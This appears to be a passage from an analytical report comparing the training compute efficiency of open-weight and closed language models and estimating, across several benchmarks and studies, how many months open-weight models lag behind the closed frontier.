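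Five of the seven pairs give a factor between 2 and 7, but they are not a random sample. Kimi K2.5, R1 and the Qwen model are known partly because they did so well with little compute. Llama 3.1 405B was also a leading open-weight model when Meta released it, and it used about twice as much compute as we would expect for its score and release date, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

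## What a difference in slope or height can mean

Most of the pairs above suggest that open-weight models reach a given score with somewhat less compute than closed models of the same date. Better methods, better training text, learning from a closed model's outputs, or a wrong compute estimate could each explain this. Some of these causes would raise the whole open-weight curve by a similar amount. Others would change its slope, or help only up to the level that closed models have already reached, so the shape of the gap can help distinguish the causes.

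### How much developers differ at equal compute

Mertens and colleagues asked whether leading companies have a "secret sauce", meaning methods of their own that get more capability from the same compute. The table converts the developer effects from their regression into compute factors relative to small developers, using the overall slope of 0.79. The ranges do not include uncertainty in the slope.

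| Developer | Models in the period | Compute factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Open-weight | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | Open-weight | 61 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | Mostly open-weight | 23 | 9 to 56 |
| xAI | Mostly closed | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly open-weight | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | Both | 6 | 2 to 19 |
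| Meta | Open-weight | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 2 | 0.6 to 8 |

The closed developers are in the middle, so these figures are no evidence that closed models have a higher curve. But they hardly rule it out, because the ranges for closed developers are very wide. Their models used perhaps three or four orders of magnitude more compute than those of small developers, and the regression has to extend the line that far to compare them. Over that distance, the slope's standard error of 0.19 becomes an error of 0.6 to 0.8 in height, which is about the standard error that the study reports for these companies.

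The factors at the top of the table are probably high partly because they leave out the compute used to train larger models that the developers relied on. Nvidia, for example, made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling the original into the smaller one. The study's figure of 10²¹·⁴ FLOP for Minitron 4B covers only the distillation. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text that other models had written. Mertens and colleagues deliberately count the use of teacher models as part of a company's technology. That makes sense for comparing companies, but the factors are too high for estimating how much compute a developer would need without a teacher.

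DeepSeek's factor is probably too low. The study puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, 19 times Epoch's figure. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so if the study counted all of them, that would explain almost all of the discrepancy. An analyst who sees a mixture-of-experts model far below the curve should check whether its compute estimate counts every parameter before concluding that its developer is inefficient.

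Models from the same developer and period also differ widely. The model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as the one at the 10th, and on MATH Level 5 it gets 186 times as much. If the differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a spread of 41 means that half the pairs of models from one developer differ by a factor of more than 4. The factor of about 5 between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 is therefore ordinary, and a single pair of models is weak evidence about two groups of developers.

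Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and company effects explain between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample. Compute matters more at the frontier, where it accounts for most of the difference between the best models and earlier ones. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to progress shared across the field and 0.3 to the company, and they subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 scored worse than expected from OpenAI's other models. By this accounting, compute explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which is the basis for the headline figure of 80–90%.

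Part of the 1.3 penalty may come from the study's high estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. With Epoch's estimate and the same slope, compute would contribute 2.1 and the penalty would fall to about 0.5. Compute would still account for most of the rise, so the main conclusion holds.

### How the slope changes the estimated height

The study's factor of 7.5 for shared progress depends heavily on the slope. The table shows the factor that each of the study's fits implies for progress between the first and last periods. These fits include separate ones for major developers' models below and above the median compute. The last column keeps the date effect at 0.69, so only the slope changes.

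| Models | Slope | Date effect | Factor with own date effect | Factor with a date effect of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 122 from major developers | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Half with less compute | 1.10 | 0.26 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Half with more compute | 0.47 | 0.80 | 51 | 30 |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that methods improved 51-fold for large models and less than twofold for small ones. New methods may well have helped large models more. But errors in the compute figures for large closed models would also flatten the slope in the upper half and inflate its factor. The date effect for the lower half is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

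The ranking of closed and open developers changes too. Across all models, OpenAI's compute factor is only 1.5 times Qwen's. In the upper half, it is 24 times Qwen's, and xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have the three largest effects. When the slope is flatter, compute accounts for less of a large model's score and the developer accounts for more. An analyst who finds that closed developers are more efficient should therefore report the slope used and repeat the calculation with a steeper one.

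### Better training data

If one group has better training text, its curve will be higher, at least among small models. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compared the effect of better text with that of improvements in model design and training. They took a typical published training recipe and a typical public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

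The advantage from carefully filtered text may shrink as models grow. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can learn from a huge, mediocre collection. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to train on it repeatedly. If open-weight developers owed their efficiency to careful filtering, their curve would be higher at low compute, and the closed curve would reach it at higher compute. The closed curve would then be steeper even if closed developers had no special method for large models.

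Part of the 12-fold gain may also come from familiarity with tests. Some of the newer collections keep the text that a classifier predicts will improve a model's performance, which comes close to training on the test task. An analyst can check for this by repeating the comparison on a private benchmark of a different kind.

### Innovations that save more compute at larger scale

A new method can also change the slope. Suppose a model trained with it on 10²³ FLOP matches one trained the old way on twice as much compute, and this factor rises to 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 8 at 10²⁷. The factor doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute, so it grows in proportion to C^p, where C is compute and p is 0.15. This multiplies the slope by 1 + p, so a slope of 10 becomes 11.5. If the factor were the same at all levels of compute, the line would move up but its slope would not change.

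*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls the two kinds of method compute-dependent and compute-independent. It estimates from published results that two compute-dependent methods reduced the compute needed, the transformer by a factor of 20 to 50 over earlier designs and mixture-of-experts models by a factor of about 7 over dense ones, which use all their parameters on every token. Its compute-independent examples include methods for encoding word order and for keeping the numbers inside the network at a stable size. In experiments on small models of two sizes, the compute-independent methods together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones.

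Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out how much of past progress depended on scale. They extended the lines from their small experiments to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that the compute needed for the same performance had fallen 3,360-fold in total since 2012.

| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to early transformers | 352 times |
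| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes they included | 2.6 times |

The first two savings grow with compute, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes combined may have saved only a factor of 20. The researchers conclude that developers with large budgets have gained far more from better algorithms than those with small budgets.

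Closed models would have a steeper slope only if they used a compute-dependent method that open models lack. If both groups use the same method, both lines become steeper by the same amount, and the group with more compute gains more simply because it is further to the right. Closed and open-weight developers have both used transformers for years, and both know how to balance model size and data. The later improvements to the transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested left its slope nearly unchanged. A steeper closed slope would therefore require some other compute-dependent method that closed developers have kept to themselves.

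How much past progress depended on scale is also uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted several equations to historical models and found that changes in the scaling exponents contributed very little. Mertens and colleagues also found no significant change in slope over time. However, they estimate a rise of 0.16 for the last period, which would widen the gap between a model at the 5th percentile of compute and one at the 95th by about 0.5 in log-odds, compared with about 0.7 for the whole date effect. Such fits have trouble separating progress that depends on scale from progress that doesn't, because newer models generally used more compute.

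The experiments, by contrast, separate the causes well, but only at tiny scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results across about five orders of magnitude. Extending the trend lines to 10²³ FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold, and the total depends heavily on where the lines end. Epoch also points out that capability kept rising in a year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods whose gains depend on compute.

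In a more recent study, *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models and found that the compute advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows as a power law with training compute. They predicted a more than 7-fold advantage at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with a seventh of the compute.

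Other work treats the saving from mixture-of-experts designs as a change in height. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of 2, and *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. Tian and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on this question, because they compared the designs at many budgets with tuned settings. Their result predicts a shallower slope for a group that still had many dense models. An analyst can check this by fitting the mixture-of-experts models separately.

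Comparing the two groups only at compute levels where both have models could entirely miss the effect of an undisclosed method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to use them. Both groups would then follow the same line at low compute, and the group with the poorer algorithms would level off first.

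Developers with little compute also find it harder to discover such methods, because these can look useless or even harmful in small experiments. But a published method is available to everyone. If closed developers had a steeper slope because of one secret method, the slopes of open-weight families should become steeper after its publication. One could test this by measuring slopes within families whose training compute is known.

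### Steep and shallow slopes that mislead

A badly trained small model makes its family's slope too steep. Suppose a family should score 120 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 130 at 10²⁵, a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the smaller model is badly trained and scores only 114, the slope becomes 16, and the developer seems unusually good at using extra compute.

*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example of a weak small model. EuroLLM-1.7B, an open-weight model for European languages, took about 4.1 × 10²² FLOP to train and averages 52% on the paper's 11 tests. The paper's own model of the same size averages 57% with a thirteenth of the compute. The comparison is a little unfair to EuroLLM, because it had to learn many languages and the tests are mostly in English. Even so, a line from this model to a larger EuroLLM would be steep partly because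 it starts so low.

To catch such cases, the researchers trained reference models of four sizes on nine collections of text, holding everything else constant. An analyst can compare a family's smallest model with these reference curves to see whether it is weak for its compute. The largest reference model has 1.7 billion parameters, so this check doesn't work for larger models. For those, the analyst can drop the family's smallest model and see whether the slope changes.

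However, some differences in slope between small models are real. One collection, MixtureVitae, ranked eighth of nine for the smallest reference models but fourth for the largest, so comparing the collections only at the smallest size would have underrated it for larger models.

Distilling a larger model into a family's small model lowers the family's slope, the opposite of what a weak small model does. If the developer in the example does this and raises the smaller model's score to 126, the slope falls to 4. Google's Gemma 2 family fits this pattern. Google distilled the 9-billion-parameter version from a larger model and trained the 27-billion-parameter version without a teacher. The slope between them is 4, compared with 21 for the first Gemma family, though with only two models in each family, noise could account for some of the difference. If closed developers distil more of their small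 models, an analyst will underestimate how much they gain from compute. Fitting only models trained without a teacher would avoid this, but it is difficult for closed families because their developers seldom disclose which models had one.

Even a real difference in slope may hold only for some tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) offer a rare comparison of slopes between closed and open training data, for models that match images with text. Models trained on OpenAI's closed collection improved more steeply at recognising objects than those trained on Re-LAION, an open collection, but less steeply at finding the right image for a caption. DataComp, another open collection, matched the closed one at recognising objects and beat it at finding images. The same could easily happen with language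 models, so an analyst should check whether the same group has the steeper slope on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

### What distillation and copying can achieve

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether greater efficiency can make up for having a tenth of the compute. A developer with less compute could invent better methods, copy other companies' methods or train on the outputs of their models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one.

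Epoch doubts that companies with less compute make up for it by inventing better methods. Scarce compute pushes companies to look for savings, and DeepSeek has produced influential methods for attention and reinforcement learning. But new methods need large experiments, which richer companies can afford. Those companies also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models.

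Developers have successfully copied each other's advances. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team had built a similar one with little public information about the original. Their system used about half the compute and scored 80 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

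However, a follower still has to do its own experiments and launch its own training run, which may take three months, while the leader keeps improving. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, which both release open-weight models, spend more compute on experiments than on final runs. Large companies can also copy back, especially from open-weight developers, who publish a lot. On the chart, copying would make the open-weight group follow the same line as the closed group, some months later. A separate date effect for each group would reveal this delay.

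The best evidence for distillation comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch collected the scores. The compute column gives Epoch's rounded estimate for R1. For the Qwen models, it gives 6 times the number of parameters times the 18 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | about 4 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
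| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7.6 × 10²³ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, compared with Qwen models that had no such training. Training on the teacher's outputs took very little compute because they came to only about 4 billion tokens. The benefit was uneven across tests. The smallest model solves 84% of the MATH problems with less than a twentieth of R1's compute, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The 32B model used about as much compute as its teacher and scored lower on every test.

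Epoch also found several-fold savings in broader evidence. Olmo 3, a fully open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time over GPT-5 mini, which is probably much smaller and which Epoch treats as distilled. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. The remaining factor of about 5 between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 is consistent with this, but it doesn't establish that distillation was the cause.

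Suppliers of closed models can also restrict access to their strongest ones. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them.

A group of distilled models would have a high curve that flattens as it approaches their teachers' level, since learning from a teacher gives a model no direct way to surpass it. Their scores should be weaker on tests of factual knowledge than on mathematics, and should rise soon after stronger closed models become available. Researchers also look for words and phrases that two models overuse in the same way. By this method, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's, but Epoch is unsure how far to trust the evidence.

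### How fast followers catch up

The strongest argument against Epoch's conclusion comes from estimates of catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. This fall reflects copying and distillation as well as new methods. Epoch's survey lists a 2025 estimate by Scher with a median of 16-fold a year. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

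At 20-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute could match today's frontier in about nine months. At the threefold rate that Epoch's survey gives for pre-training alone, it would take just over two years. The faster rate would also reduce the remaining factor between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 from 4.8 to about 2, because more of Kimi's advantage would come from its later release. Two of Alibaba's models suggest that such rates are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with a tenth of the training compute, a pace of about 40-fold a year. (It is a reasoning model, so it uses more compute per question in return.)

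Scher picks a capability level, finds the successive models that reached it with less compute than any before, and fits a line through them. Often only a few models qualify. At one level, the line showed the required compute falling 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example: GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the required compute would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Grok 4 was probably trained inefficiently, so the drop is weak evidence of progress in methods. The fitted line also tends to pass through models whose compute has been underestimated, because they appear to be the most efficient.

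Other estimates are lower. Ho and colleagues estimate 6-fold a year with their main method, which assumes that progress raises the line without changing its slope. Epoch's survey gives a best guess of about 10-fold when training after the first stage is included, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Catch-up of several-fold a year therefore seems likely, and 20-fold is possible.

However quickly a follower matches each closed model, it could still be behind the next one. Scher's estimate is for reaching a fixed target, but the frontier moves while the follower approaches it. Some of the fall in compute also depends on the leader, because other companies can use its model as a teacher and see from it what is possible. If open-weight models keep up this way, the compute they need for a given score should fall fastest just after a closed model first reaches that score, and more slowly later.

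*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that developers with modest budgets could progress much more slowly if frontier companies kept their data and methods secret. In its model, these developers still catch up eventually unless shared progress stops entirely.

### Matching patterns to causes

Several causes can act at once, and a single chart seldom identifies one of them. The table lists what to check first.

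| Pattern on the chart | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One group is ahead by a similar compute factor at every level | Methods that work at any scale, or tuning to the tests | Repeat the comparison on private tests and at several assumed slopes |
| The closed lead grows with compute | A compute-dependent method that open-weight developers lack | Compare slopes within families of one generation |
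| Open-weight models lead at low compute and the lines then meet | Better filtering of text, which helps small models most | Refit using only large models |
| The open-weight curve is high but flattens near the closed frontier | Distillation from closed models | Compare knowledge with mathematics, and look for gains after new closed releases |
| Open-weight models follow the closed line some months later | Copying of published or leaked methods | Give each group its own date effect |
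| One family is unusually steep | A weak smallest model | Drop that model, or compare it with a reference curve |
| One family is unusually shallow | Distilled small models | Refit using only models without a teacher |
| The closed line is flat and closed developers look very efficient | Errors in closed compute estimates | Repeat with a steeper slope and without speculative estimates |
| A mixture-of-experts model lies far below the line | Someone counted its total parameters | Recalculate with active parameters |
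| The steeper group changes from test to test | Training data that suits different tasks | Report each kind of task separately |

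## Turning the gap into months

Copying and distillation let a developer follow the leaders with less compute, but they take time. Published estimates of the resulting lag in 2026 range from about two to ten months, mainly because researchers count differently and use different tests. Researchers can also convert a lag into a rough estimate of how much less compute a follower needs, if they know how fast compute is growing and methods are improving.

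### How researchers count the lag

The usual method is to take the best open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. Raschka did this with the Progress Index, a scale from Artificial Analysis that stays the same over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. Neither model had changed by 3 December, but the lag had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed.

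The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out. If each new open-weight leader arrived 64 days behind and stayed in the lead for 60 days, the lag would rise from 64 to 124 days and average 94. Measuring the lag only on release days would give about two months, while averaging it over all days would give about three.

Release dates can also understate the gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Unless open-weight developers wait as long to release their models, closed developers are further ahead internally than release dates suggest.

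Comparing an open-weight model with earlier closed models shows how old its level of capability is. To a buyer or a government, it matters more how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, which isn't known yet. An average of past waits is a poor guide to that if it leaves out the closed advances that open-weight models haven't yet matched. Suppose open-weight models matched three closed advances after 3, 4 and 5 months but still haven't matched two others after 8 months. The three finished waits average 4 months, but all five will average at least 5.6.

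An analyst can measure the lag at many score thresholds on each benchmark, for example one every 5 percentage points, instead of comparing only the best scores. The lag at a threshold is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross it. This gives more data but requires judgement, because the first model capable of crossing a threshold may never have taken the test. The first model recorded as crossing it also tends to have had a lucky run. If testers run more closed models than open ones, the closed group has more chances of an early lucky score, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

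The treatment of statistical ties can matter even more. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on the ECI with earlier closed leaders. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up with a closed leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. The average lag was four months under this rule, but six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate.

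The lag can change a lot depending on which scores count as ties. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was 153 days old at that point, scores 153.5, so by the stricter rule K2.6 was at least five months behind. If K2.6 instead counted as tied with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), but not with Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3), the lag would run from the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February and would be only 74 days.

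The 5% rule is useful for testing whether the data rule out a tie, but it understates the typical lag because noisier scores produce more ties, which shorten the measured lag. The gap in points supports the stricter figure. It averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and the ECI frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, closed developers take about 7 months to gain 8 points, and the interval corresponds to 6 to 9 months. The gap also changes within a release cycle. Mozilla reported a gap of 5 ECI points on 1 September 2026, or about four months of progress.

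### How the lag depends on the test

The threshold method gives a lag of 4–6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months on eight private ones. Tuning to public tests would shorten the public lag, and faulty hosting could lengthen the private one. The ECI relies on public results, so its six-month estimate may be too short.

Different tests can also give different dates for when open-weight models caught up with the same closed model. Raschka finds that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, counting from the day OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. On Cloutier and colleagues' set of reasoning benchmarks, R1 was still 12.1 points short of o1, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with a new version in May 2025, after 8.5 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and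 found that no open-weight model had caught up with o1 after 11 months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compared two open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

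The lag was longer in AISI's simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

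AISI gave each model the same number of tokens. At the developers' list prices, a long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts with an open-weight model, so the lag may be shorter at equal cost.

Epoch estimates a gap of 6–7 months for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's index of hacking skill, between GPT-5.4 from March 2026 (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores on this index rest on only a few tests. The estimate is for mid-October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for at least eight weeks, so the model was probably no more than about five months behind at its release. This agrees with AISI's result for short tasks.

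A single model can lag by different amounts in different skills. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, but matched only GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability, a lag of six months. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

Mozilla instead fitted trend lines to METR's time horizons. It estimates that open-weight models lag by about 4.4 months and that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. At that ratio, if the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can handle tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla calls this a simplified reproduction of METR's analysis, and METR has tested few open-weight models, so the lag estimate is not precise to a tenth of a month.

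| Tests | Models or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, a tie counts as catching up | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| ECI, higher central estimate required | January to May 2026 | 6 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 |
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2.1 |
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 3.1 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at release | 4–5 |
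| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 at release | almost 7 |
| Epoch's index of hacking skill | GLM-5.3 in October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 |
| METR's time horizons | Trend lines, September 2026 | 4.4 |

Six months seems a better central estimate of the current general lag than four. The gap may be larger in everyday work than on any of these tests. Cloutier and colleagues preferred to work with Claude Fable 5, even though the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher on their own benchmarks. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, and the closed models did best on coding and data analysis. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks like these.

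### From months to compute

Suppose that today's most capable model took C operations to train and that compute at the frontier grows r-fold each year. The leading model of L years ago then used C / r^L. Methods have improved since, and if the compute needed for a given capability falls a-fold each year, a developer can now match that older model with a^L times less compute than it took originally. A follower who is L years behind therefore needs

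C / (r × a)^L

or (r × a)^L times less compute than the leader. The product r × a is the yearly growth of effective compute. With r = 5 and a = 3, a follower four months behind can have 15^(1/3), or about 2.5, times less compute than the leader.

The formula also works in reverse. A follower with R times less compute should be behind by

L = log(R) / log(r × a)

years. For a tenfold difference in compute, this is 1 / 1.18 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. The formula assumes that both groups have equally good methods at any given date and that their curves are parallel.

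The value of r comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which still put the growth of frontier training compute at 5-fold a year in November 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6, and using either end would change the factor of 2.5 only to 2.3 or 2.6. The value of a is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3-fold to 4-fold a year, but one researcher's personal best guess, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, is about 10-fold. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests an even higher rate for followers, although its trends at three capability levels correspond to only 16-fold to 26-fold.

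| a (yearly fall in compute needed) | r × a | Times less compute at a 4-month lag | At 6 months | At 9 months | Lag with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 12 months |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 10 months |
| 10 | 50 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 19 | 7 months |
| 20 | 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 6 months |
| 60 | 300 | 6.7 | 17 | 72 | 5 months |

Many open-weight developers have around a tenth of the frontier companies' compute, yet Epoch's headline lag is only four months. With a = 3, a four-month lag accounts for a factor of only 2.5 of this tenfold gap, leaving a factor of 4 unexplained. Even with a = 60, it doesn't quite account for the whole gap.

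Faster progress in methods, meaning a larger a, helps explain this only if r really is 5. That figure is the annual growth in compute for the largest training runs, which don't always produce the most capable models. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about a fiftieth as much compute as Grok 4, the largest known run, and scores higher on the ECI. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, compute grew only about 1.6-fold a year. With r = 1.6 and a = 10, the product is 16, so a developer with a tenth of the compute should again be about ten months behind.

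The lag can also be checked using the ECI, without r or a. If closed and open-weight models lie on the same line, a developer with a tenth of the compute scores lower by the slope of that line. The frontier rises by 14 points a year, so the expected lag in years is the slope divided by 14. This is about ten months for a slope of 12, the median within the model families compared earlier, and seven months for a slope of 8. A four-month lag would require a slope below 5. Some recent families, such as gpt-oss, have slopes of about 4, but distillation into their smaller models may have flattened them. If slopes this shallow also hold for large models trained without a teacher, there is no mismatch between the compute gap and a four-month lag.

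Much of the mismatch probably comes from the four-month figure. The average gap of 8 points corresponds to about seven months of frontier progress, and with r × a = 15, a seven-month lag would account for 4.7 times less compute. This leaves a factor of about 2 unexplained, which is less than the uncertainty in most compute estimates for closed models. With the nine-month lag typical of private benchmarks, the unexplained factor is 1.3. Distillation could easily account for either factor.

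Kimi K2.5 is harder to explain. After 173 days, it came within 1.8 points of GPT-5 with an eleventh of the compute. Even after correcting for the difference in score, the compute needed to reach a given score would have had to fall about 80-fold a year. The researcher who guessed 10-fold gave an 80% range that ends at 50-fold, so distillation or an error in the compute estimate for GPT-5 is a likelier explanation.

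The formula estimates changes in the lag more reliably than the lag itself, because a constant efficiency advantage cancels out. If the lag stays the same while both growth rates hold, open-weight developers must be increasing their compute as fast as closed ones. Each time their compute halves relative to the leaders' compute, the lag should grow by about three months if r × a is 15, or two months if it is 50.

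### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use a different set of benchmarks for each. They scale the scores on each benchmark so that the era's best result is 100, then average across benchmarks. They find that the time open-weight models took to catch up with the first closed model of each era roughly halved from one era to the next. Catching up took 8.5 months for reasoning. For agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

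Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which model counts as the first of its era. The researchers chose Opus 4.5 as the start of the agent era because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2 did better on their benchmarks. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the time fell by less than a third. The first reasoning gap was also much smaller than the one before it. R1 was 12.1 points behind o1, while Llama 2 70B had been 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

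An open-weight model that matches the first model of an era can still be behind the frontier. By the time DeepSeek matched o1, OpenAI and Google had already released stronger reasoning models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, leading closed models came out every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. The 8.5-month gap in the reasoning era therefore covered about two releases, and the 4.8-month gap in the agent era covered almost three. Counted in releases, open-weight models were no closer to the frontier, although each release may now be a smaller step.

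Other evidence on the trend is mixed. In hacking, AISI found that the lag for open-weight models shrank from 6–10 months in January–September 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. But the newer range is based on two models, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026. Across the 17 public and private benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch's average lag on the ECI also rose, from three months for January 2023–October 2025 to four months for early 2026. Raschka's lags at release haven't fallen steadily either: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

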